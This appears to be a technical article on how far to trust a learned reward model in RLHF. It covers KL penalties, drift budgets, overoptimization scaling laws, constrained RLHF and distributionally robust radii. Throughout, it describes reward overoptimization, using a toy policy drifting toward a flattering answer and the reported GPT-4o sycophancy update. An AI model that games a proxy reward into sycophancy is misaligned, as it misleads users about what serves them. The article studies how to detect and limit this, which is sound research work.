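# How to calibrate distrust of a learned reward model

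## What is being set, and why the best setting is hidden

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People cannot read every answer the model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model's predictions are then used as scores to train the language model. These scores are only estimates of what people want, and training strongly favors answers that score well, including those that score well by mistake. Every version of RLHF therefore needs some number that sets how far to trust the scores. The model barely improves if this setting is too cautious, but a setting that is too bold makes the model worse while its scores go up, so developers cannot detect the decline from the scores.

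### From comparisons to a reward

The judgments are usually comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade one on a scale. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons to train a model that summarizes Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). OpenAI then used much the same method to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

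The reward model is itself a language model, except that its last layer outputs a single number, R(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to human choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

When two responses have equal scores, people have a 50% chance of preferring either one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 4 means 98%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, by minimizing the average of −log σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)).

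The formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team set it so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

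A reward model can judge responses like those in its training data about as well as a person can. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data 70% of the time. But most of the InstructGPT comparisons involved responses from early, supervised versions of the model, and the next stage of training moves the model away from such responses.

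### Training against the reward

Researchers call the model in training the policy, written π, and the frozen copy it started from the reference policy, π_ref. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The score is the proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, meaning what people would judge on reflection, which nobody fully observes. Since the two can differ, the standard objective charges the policy for moving:

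maximize E[R(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[R] is the average proxy reward of the policy's responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x)·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), summed over responses y

The logarithm measures how much more probable each response has become, and the sum averages this over the policy's current responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If the policy always gave a response that the reference policy gave one time in a thousand, the divergence would be log 1000, or about 6.9. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those in the reward model's training data.

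For a single prompt, the best policy under this objective has an exact formula. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing, and that condition works out to R(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) being the same number for every response. Rearranging gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(R(x, y)/β)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(R/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A large β leaves the policy close to where it started. As β shrinks toward zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring response. Real training only approximates this optimum.

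### A price in the reward model's own units

β enters the solution only through the ratio R/β. Double every score and double β, and the policy is unchanged. Double every score and leave β alone, and the effect is the same as cutting β in half. A β of 0.1 is therefore neither strict nor lax until someone says how widely the scores spread.

Published values of β reveal little on their own about how much a reward is distrusted. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of methods for learning from preferences, used a β of 0.05. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used values as high as 500 because its reward was a negative mean squared error with a large magnitude. It would be a mistake to infer ten thousand times as much distrust from a β that is ten thousand times larger.

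The Bradley-Terry formula ties a gap of 1 to a 73% preference, so the unit of reward depends on how noisy the raters are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that a more general model divides each gap by a noise scale, which Bradley-Terry assumes to be 1. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every gap, so that a pair the raters ordered correctly 90% of the time becomes a pair they order correctly 75% of the time. A reward model fitted to the noisier labels learns gaps half the size for responses of unchanged quality, which makes the old β twice as strict. This may be the right direction, since noisier labels deserve less trust, but nothing ensures that it is the right amount.

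The training algorithm can change the units again. GRPO, a relative of PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation, as *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) explains. Training then trades drift against standard deviations of the score, so the exchange rate between drift and raw score differs from prompt to prompt.

Some evidence suggests that the problem of units matters less in practice than in theory. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that its PPO runs were quite robust to reward models with very different output ranges. But the right value of β still depended on the reward model. The project lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325 for its largest reward models, with 70 billion parameters, because those runs benefited from a weaker penalty, while runs with smaller reward models did not.

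A developer can sidestep the units by fixing the amount of drift instead of its price. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that training runs often adjust β as they go, to hold the KL divergence near a target. Doubling every score leaves such a budget untouched. It doesn't say what the budget should be, though, and that question is the harder one. (The notation is a trap of its own. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β where most papers would write 1/β, so a larger β there means more pressure on the policy.)

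### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

Overoptimization is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert stresses in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that an overoptimized policy has improved at the task the reward model measures, even on new prompts. The true reward falls because that measure was never quite right. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes the failure to distribution shift, in which the policy's responses stop resembling those in the reward model's training data and the reward model becomes inaccurate on them.

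This happened in a widely used product when OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that made the model validate nearly anything users told it. OpenAI rolled the update back three days later. According to Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt off", but no evaluation tracked sycophancy.

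Studying the effect carefully would require human ratings at every stage of many training runs, which would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized policies against the proxies alone. Because scoring a response with the gold model takes little compute, they could plot both rewards side by side. The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

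The gold model is deliberately much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the network that has to learn them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same approach at larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

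A gold model is itself a learned model with errors, so the best setting in such an experiment is only the one that scores highest under the gold model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. The paper notes that this does not establish that the gold model judges well the stories the policies later wrote. Still, the effect is not an artifact of using a gold model, because Stiennon and colleagues found it with human raters in 2020. When they optimized hard enough, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with what people preferred.

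### A case with three responses

A toy example small enough to check by hand shows the whole problem. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: an adequate one, a good one, and a flattering one that people would dislike on reflection. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 4. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The reward model is right about two of the responses and badly wrong about the flattering one, which hardly ever came up. The formula for the best policy then gives:

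| β | P(adequate) | P(good) | P(flattering) | KL divergence | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.520 | 0.006 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.624 | 0.031 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.452 | 0.457 | 2.68 | 2.28 | −0.46 |

As β is lowered to about 1, training works as its designers hoped, mostly by replacing adequate answers with good ones. Below that, the flattering answer takes over. Giving it every time would produce a KL divergence of 6.9, so at β = 1 the penalty would be 6.9, more than the answer's score of 4. At β = 0.5 the penalty would be under 3.5, less than the score. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores. If the same reward model gave scores twice as large, a developer who kept β = 1 would get the result in the bottom row.

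The proxy column only rises, and this follows from a general rule. Shapira and colleagues show that under light optimization, the average of any property of the responses changes in proportion to its covariance with the proxy reward. The same rule applies at every later stage, with the covariance taken over the policy's current responses, because reweighting an already reweighted policy is the same operation carried further. The proxy reward's covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so in this idealized setting the proxy curve cannot fall. The true reward rises as long as its covariance with the proxy reward over the policy's current responses is positive, and it peaks when that covariance falls to zero.

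The peak in the example lies near β = 1.06, but it moves if only the true reward of the flattering response changes. If people would value that response at 4, the reward model is perfect and the best β is as close to zero as possible. If they would value it at −20, the best β is about 2.9. Between these two cases, the best drift budget falls from 6.9 units of KL divergence to about 0.02. Every proxy score and KL reading in the table stays the same, so a developer could not use them to tell which case is real.

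Tests on data from before training do not help much either. On the reference policy's responses, the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward is 0.93. The proxy would also correctly order more than 99% of pairs of different responses drawn from that policy. Both figures are high because the reference policy so rarely gives the flattering response.

Raychev and colleagues found something similar with real models. They trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of generative reward models, which are language models that read two stories and write which is better. One such judge, with 4 billion parameters, matched the gold model's verdicts on 60% of held-out pairs before they trained it and 83% after. The policy that learned from the trained judge reached the higher peak in the gold model's ratings, 803 on an Elo scale like the one used in chess. By step 460, however, it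 had dropped to 501, while the policy that learned from the untrained judge was at 542, so which judge was the better choice depended on when training stopped.

### Other places to put the caution

The KL coefficient discounts all movement away from the reference policy, whether or not the reward model is reliable where the policy is going. Another approach puts the doubt on the reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat every reward function s within a distance δ of the proxy as possible. This collection is the ambiguity set, and δ is its radius. The standard robust policy does as well as it can under the worst member of the set:

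maximize over π the minimum of E[s(x, y)] over all s with ‖s − R‖ ≤ δ

Increasing δ makes the policy rely less on the proxy and hedge more. Wang and colleagues prefer to minimize regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same reward, but their version also needs a δ.

Caution can also target particular responses. If the reward model supplies a mean estimate μ and a variance σ² for each response, typically from several separately trained copies, training can replace the score with

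μ(x, y) − λ·σ²(x, y)

The weight λ sets the penalty for each unit of variance. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a default of λ = 1/(2β) for uncertainty that follows a bell curve. Their derivation uses a single coefficient both to restrain the policy and to guard against errors in the reward, though they note that the two need not coincide. Using this default still requires choosing β.

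All of these numbers depend on the reward's scale. If all the scores double, β and δ must double and λ must halve to keep the policy the same. Choosing them also requires the fact missing from the example, that the proxy overrates the flattering response by 6. An ambiguity set that adds up the errors across responses needs a radius of at least 6 to contain the true reward, and a penalty must equal 6 to correct the score fully. If all the copies of the reward model share the mistake, the variance is zero and no λ can produce that penalty.

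Researchers disagree about how to respond. Some treat drift as the best available sign of danger and limit how far the policy may move. Others derive the radius of an ambiguity set from the preference data, or allow for more error as the policy drifts. Some penalize uncertainty because they expect reward models to disagree where they are wrong, and others would rather repair the reward than discount it. Much of the dispute is about whether drift and disagreement track the errors that policies exploit. The rest is about whether anyone can tune the setting without a trusted measure, such as fresh human labels, and how many labels that would take.

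## Limiting how far the policy may move

The most common way to limit trust in a reward model is to limit how far the policy may move from the reference policy. The reward model is most reliable near the reference policy, and its mistakes about other responses do harm only if the policy starts to give those responses. Limiting the distance guards against all of these mistakes, even if developers don't know what they are.

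Drift is also easy to measure without human labels. The policy and the reference model both assign an exact probability to every response, so developers can estimate the KL divergence by averaging log(π/π_ref) over responses that the policy already generates during training.

A cap on KL divergence also limits the possible damage if the true rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy within K units of KL divergence from the reference can then gain at most σ√(2K) in average true reward, where σ is the curve's standard deviation. The same proof with the sign of the reward reversed shows that it can't lose more than that either. With a budget of 2 units, the average can't fall by more than two standard deviations, however wrong the reward model is. But the assumption fails when a rare response is disastrous, and the loss can then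 exceed the bound. In the example with three responses, always giving the flattering answer lowers the true reward by 2.4, while the formula allows a loss of only 1.8.

Advocates of this approach choose the drift budget empirically. They let the policy drift, occasionally check it against a trusted measure, and keep the amount of drift at which that measure peaks. They don't need a theory of the reward model's errors, as long as the trusted measure has a single peak as drift increases.

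### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used an early version of this method to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. It applied the standard KL penalty and rescaled the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses, which removes much of the problem of units.

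Labelers in the style tasks judged only the style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, as well as to guard against errors in the reward model. The best β for such a task therefore depends partly on what the labelers were told to ignore.

They used a fixed β in some experiments, but runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In other experiments they therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β:

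e_t = clip((KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t·(1 + 0.1·e_t)

The first line computes the relative error and limits it to 20% in either direction. The second raises β when the policy has drifted further than the target and lowers it when the policy has drifted less. Because of the limit, β changes by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. One experiment used a target of 8.

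A controller this slow can let the policy move too far and then overcorrect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO used an adaptive controller that started at β = 0.05, and its reward began to drop midway through training because the policy had moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. A controller also needs a target and a starting value. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched starting values from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded every run with a final KL divergence above 20. That cutoff was the limit that mattered, and it was based on experience that higher divergences tended to go with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

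Lambert writes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that practice has since returned to small fixed coefficients. TRL, a popular training library, dropped its adaptive controller in a rewrite, and the open-source codebase open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05. An advantage of a fixed coefficient over a fixed limit on movement is that a policy with more to gain moves further. But a flaw in the reward model can look like a large gain, and then the policy moves further toward the flaw.

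A few researchers have instead made the coefficient more adaptive. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets a separate β for each training example. It applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method reweights the outputs of the current and reference policies to estimate how a policy trained with a slightly different β would behave. This takes almost no extra computation.

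### Coefficients in recent recipes

Lambert reports in *Regularization* that most RLHF implementations still include a KL penalty toward a reference policy as of 2026. The coefficients in recent open recipes, most of which use GRPO, are small. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists β = 0.002 for training against a reward model. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) lists 0.001, with a 27-billion-parameter language model as the judge. *PAIR* (2026) uses 0.01 for an agent whose reward comes from a learned probe, a small predictor that reads a model's internal state.

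Recipes that score responses by fixed rules use similar or larger values of β. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with β = 0.01. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) uses a table of fixed rewards and penalties, with β = 0.02. A rule that checks the answer is harder to fool than a learned model, so these recipes would have the smallest coefficients on the list if β reflected distrust of the reward, but they don't.

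Published values of β may not be comparable. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL divergence of a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token (a word or piece of a word). A recipe that averages over tokens instead of summing penalises the same drift far less at the same β. For a response of 512 tokens, a coefficient of 0.001 on the sum has the same effect as about 0.5 on the average. Copying β from a published table without checking whether it applies to the sum or the average could change the strength of the penalty several hundredfold.

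Three recent papers compared several values of β, with very different results. *iGRPO* (2026), on mathematical and other reasoning, found little difference between values from 0 to 0.001 and settled on 0, as many recipes for tasks with checkable answers do. *PAIR* found that values of 0.1 or more visibly slowed learning. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move to a target viewpoint. The model succeeded 24.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, but afterwards only 15.0% of the time with β = 0.05 and 9.4% with β = 0.01. Training did harm at both settings, though less with the tighter limit. An advocate of measurement would point out that the comparison still identified the best of these options, which was to leave the model unchanged.

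### Clipping the KL estimate

A penalty is only as reliable as its estimate of drift, and a few responses can dominate that estimate. A response that the policy has made far more likely can have a log ratio near 7, while most others are near zero. Developers often stabilize the estimate by clipping each log ratio to between −τ and τ.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, work out what this costs. They bound the gap between the objective a developer measures on a batch of responses and the one the developer wants, which uses the true reward and the exact KL divergence. Part of the gap is sampling noise, which shrinks with more data and grows with τ. Another part comes from the reward model's errors, and clipping has no direct effect on it. The rest is a bias of at most

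β·E[max(|log(π/π_ref)| − τ, 0)]

This is the average amount that clipping cuts off, times β, and no quantity of data removes it.

Balancing the noise against the bias gives a rule for τ. With n prompts, m responses to each, and a probability ε that the bound fails, the threshold should clip this share of the responses:

2·(√(log(4/ε)/(2n)) + √(log(4/ε)/(2nm)))

For 1,024 prompts with 8 responses each and ε = 5%, the rule clips the most extreme 12.5%. With 10,000 prompts, it clips 4%. Tang and colleagues call the rule a practical heuristic when the threshold and the estimate come from the same batch, because their proof assumes a threshold fixed in advance.

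The rule makes sense for getting a stable estimate, but it may be a poor guide to safety. The responses with the largest log ratios include those the policy has moved toward most, which the penalty is meant to restrain. In the three-response example at β = 1, the flattering answer makes up 3% of the policy's output and has a log ratio of 3.4, which clipping the top 12.5% would cut to about 0.55. Even a threshold of 3 makes the penalty ineffective. A policy that always flatters would get a reward of 4 and a penalty of 3, for a net score of 1, while the policy that was best before clipping would score only 0.57. A developer who clips log ratios should at least inspect the responses affected.

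### Where the true reward peaks

In the classic measurement of the peak, from 2022, Gao and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against their proxy reward models, with no KL penalty in most runs. They also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so it doesn't have to be estimated.

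They plotted the gold reward against d = √KL, with the starting policy's reward set to zero, and found that two simple formulas fit:

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)

The constant a sets the early gains, and b sets how quickly further drift reduces them. Both have to be fitted, and they differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to the reward model failing on responses unlike its training data.

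Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n from results up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while b fell smoothly as they grew. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one. If that holds generally, developers could find the budget on a small policy and reuse it on a large one.

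The best distance follows from setting the slope of each curve to zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. For best-of-n it is a − 2b·d. So the best distances are

Reinforcement learning: d* = exp(a/b − 1), with a peak gold reward of b·d*

Best-of-n: d* = a/(2b), with a peak gold reward of a²/(4b)

If a = 1 and b = 0.3 in reinforcement learning, then d* = exp(2.33) = 10.3, so the best KL divergence is about 106 and the peak gold reward is 3.09. If a developer overestimates a by 10%, the formula puts the best KL divergence at about 207, nearly twice the right value. But the gold reward there is still 2.88, only about 7% below the peak.

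The curve is flat near its top, so a budget can be well off without costing much. If d is s times the best distance, the policy keeps a fraction s(1 − log s) of the peak gain in reinforcement learning and s(2 − s) in best-of-n, whatever a and b are:

| KL divergence, relative to the best | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% | 75% |
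| one half | 95% | 91% |
| the best | 100% | 100% |
| twice | 92% | 83% |
| four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | −195% |

Overshooting costs more than undershooting by the same factor, so a developer in doubt should choose the smaller budget.

This tolerance has limits, because in reinforcement learning the best distance depends exponentially on a/b. In the same example, overestimating a by 20% loses 35% of the peak gain, and overestimating it by 30% loses all of it. Errors matter more with a better reward model. With b = 0.2, overestimating a by 10% loses 18% of the peak gain. It is therefore much safer to track a trusted measure during training and see where it peaks than to fit a and b early and extrapolate.

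The exact formula is uncertain too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement-learning curve on DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. The curve fit with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. The reinforcement-learning and best-of-n curves are similar near the peak and diverge beyond it, where a wrong forecast does the most harm.

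### Stopping early

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, so its effect resembled stopping the training run early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, but that isn't useful without a higher gold reward.

An idealized version of training shows why limiting the number of training steps might have the same effect as a KL penalty. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η·R), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t steps from π_ref, the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(tη·R), which is exactly the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(tη). Training longer therefore moves the policy along the same path as lowering β.

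On this view, a developer who chooses β is really choosing how far the policy drifts. Instead of training once for every candidate β, the developer can train once without a penalty, save the policy at intervals, and keep the version that scores best on a trusted measure.

The penalty may still be useful, because this result is uncertain. Gao and colleagues warned that it could be particularly sensitive to other training settings, and neural networks don't follow the idealized path exactly. *PAIR* gives a practical reason to keep a small penalty, which is that it can make a good stopping point easier to find, even though it may not raise peak performance. With β = 0, success on validation tasks had one brief peak. With β = 0.01, there were several good stopping points, near steps 100, 300 and 350.

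A KL budget set for one algorithm also may not suit another. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a lot and add little divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

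### A budget that depends on the data

More preference data should make a reward model safe to follow further. Aouad and colleagues argue that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Roughly speaking, a KL divergence of K lets a policy pick the best of e^K responses. But M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true reward is therefore at most

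σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once the policy has drifted by about log(pM), further drift can't raise this ceiling and risks overoptimization. Because this limit grows logarithmically, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6, so five hundred times as much data supports only about twice the drift.

Their experiments support the slow growth. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a curve in log M for 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. But these fits test the height of the peak, while the advice about where to set the budget rests on the theory. The experiments also used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of sampled responses instead of training a policy. PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently, so a budget of 12 could stop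 it well before its peak. The logarithm is a reasonable guide to how a budget should change as the dataset grows, but developers still have to determine the initial budget by measurement.

### Capping each reward

A single KL budget limits only the policy's total drift, which is a problem when the reward has several parts. One part may still be a good guide at a distance where another has become misleading. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) gives each part its own limit, called the proxy point, which is the level of that reward at which overoptimization begins.

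They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity stood in for the true reward. To find the proxy points, they trained policies on each reward alone without a KL penalty and recorded both rewards and the evaluation score during training. They then fitted a smooth surface to the scores and used the two reward values at its highest point as thresholds. Because the rewards were correlated, these thresholds differed from the peaks found separately for each reward. They also worked better.

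The next step reverses the usual objective. Instead of maximizing the rewards with a penalty on drift, the most successful version minimizes drift while requiring each average reward R_i to equal its threshold θ_i. Training looks for a balance point of

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ μ_i·(R_i − θ_i)

The weights μ_i, known as Lagrange multipliers, adjust during training. When a reward is below its threshold, its weight rises and training puts more emphasis on increasing it. When the reward exceeds the threshold, the weight falls and can turn negative, which pushes the reward back down. Practitioners don't have to choose β or the relative weights of the rewards, but they do have to find the thresholds.

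This version did better than ordinary PPO when each method had ten preliminary runs for tuning, and it held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too high or too low made the final policy worse. Moskovitz and colleagues also found thresholds within a single run using the Nelder-Mead method, which tries a few pairs of thresholds, evaluates the policy at each, and moves toward the better ones. This saved a lot of computation, though the search sometimes settled on a local peak. The range of workable thresholds was small enough that the first guesses had a fair chance of being decent.

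The evidence comes from one small model, two rewards and a rough stand-in for the truth, so it supports the idea more than the particular method. Convergence was also guaranteed only for the average of the policies produced during training, not for the final one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses that gap for a related family of constrained methods.

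With only one reward, capping its score has much the same effect as capping drift, since the two rise together. The score may be the better measure when the algorithm changes. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of the KL divergence. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model. It located the proxy point against a gold model in several runs and kept the most conservative value, which is sensible because overshooting does much more harm than stopping short. Finding that value still required the gold model, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tried in their own work, with or without constraints, also required at least some access to the true objective.

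## Choosing the radius of an ambiguity set

Finding the peak of a trusted measure takes fresh human labels or a gold model, and developers may have neither. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) tries to set the amount of caution from the preference data alone. Ordinary training fits a reward model to the comparisons that developers happened to collect. DRO fits it to the worst case among all the distributions of comparisons close to that one:

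minimize over reward models the maximum of E_P[loss] over all P with D(P, P_n) ≤ δ

Here P_n is the observed distribution of comparisons, the loss is the usual −log σ of the score gap, D is a measure of distance between distributions, and δ is the radius. A radius of zero gives ordinary training. Established statistical methods can estimate how far a sample is likely to lie from its population, so δ could in principle be set from the size of the dataset instead of by trial and error.

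### Three measures of distance

The size of an ambiguity set depends on how one measures distance. Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. KL divergence, which the drift penalty also uses, is applied here to the data instead of the policy. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the probability has to move. It is the smallest possible average distance moved, given a chosen measure of distance between outcomes.

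Suppose a policy's responses earn a reward of 1 on 90% of prompts and fail on the other 10%. With a radius of 0.1, the worst average reward in each set is:

| Set | What the worst case changes | If failures earn 0 | If failures earn −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| observed data only | nothing | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| total variation | failures rise to 20% of prompts | 0.80 | −1.20 |
| KL | failures rise to 26% of prompts | 0.74 | −1.83 |
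| Wasserstein, on reward values | rewards fall by 0.1 on average | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The first two sets subtract much more when the failures are made worse, because these sets change how often failures occur. The Wasserstein set subtracts 0.1 either way. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) gives a similar example in which one of 51 data points becomes an outlier. The KL divergence between the observed and target distributions stays at 0.52, since no probabilities change, while the Wasserstein distance rises from 1.85 to 1.92. The worst-case cost in the KL set rises substantially even though the true expected cost stays the same.

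A more serious limitation of KL sets for reward models is that they can only reweight what the data already contain. If no comparison includes a flattering response, no KL set includes one, whatever its radius. A Wasserstein set can include outcomes that nobody has observed, but it requires a measure of distance between two pieces of text, which is hard to define well.

Reusing a radius from one kind of set for another also makes little sense, because a radius of 0.1 is a share of the data under total variation but an amount of reward in the Wasserstein row above.

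### What the set surrounds

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label, and developers can doubt any of these. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Xu, Vemuri and colleagues put a Wasserstein or KL set around all of them jointly. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Kim, Verma and colleagues object that the worst-case distribution can then concentrate on very unlikely prompts or responses, which makes training cautious about cases that hardly matter. They put their own set around only the labels.

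*TPO* (October 2026) uses one radius for the mix of groups in the data and, within each group, one for prompts and another for preferences. Groups have no natural distance between them, so *TPO* sets the distance between any two to 1, which turns the Wasserstein distance into total variation. Separate radii are sensible because a developer may know the prompts well and the raters badly, but the developer must then choose two radii for each group, plus one for the mix.

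*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, compares this approach to robust control, where engineers hedge against errors in their model of how a system behaves. The set of reward functions around the proxy, described earlier, instead concerns what responses are worth, which a set around the data addresses only indirectly.

### Covering the truth with a stated probability

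The most direct rule is to make the radius δ just large enough that the set contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. For Wasserstein sets this works badly in high dimensions, because the distance between a sample of size n and its population shrinks only like n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data, and language models represent text with thousands of dimensions.

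Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, avoid this with a weaker requirement. The set must contain some distribution for which the true best parameters would be the best choice, but it need not contain the true distribution. Their radius is the smallest one that meets this requirement with the desired probability.

The simplest case is estimating an average. To give a sample a different average, the smallest average distance its points must move equals the gap between the two averages. The 95% radius is therefore the margin of error, 1.96·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation. With s = 1, it is 0.196 for 100 observations and 0.0196 for 10,000.

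The same idea gives a rule for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. If the worst case may change the features but not the labels, DRO is ordinary logistic regression with an added penalty of δ·‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the size of the weight vector. To find δ, one draws random vectors from a normal distribution with the same second moments as the features and divides the 95th percentile of their lengths by √n.

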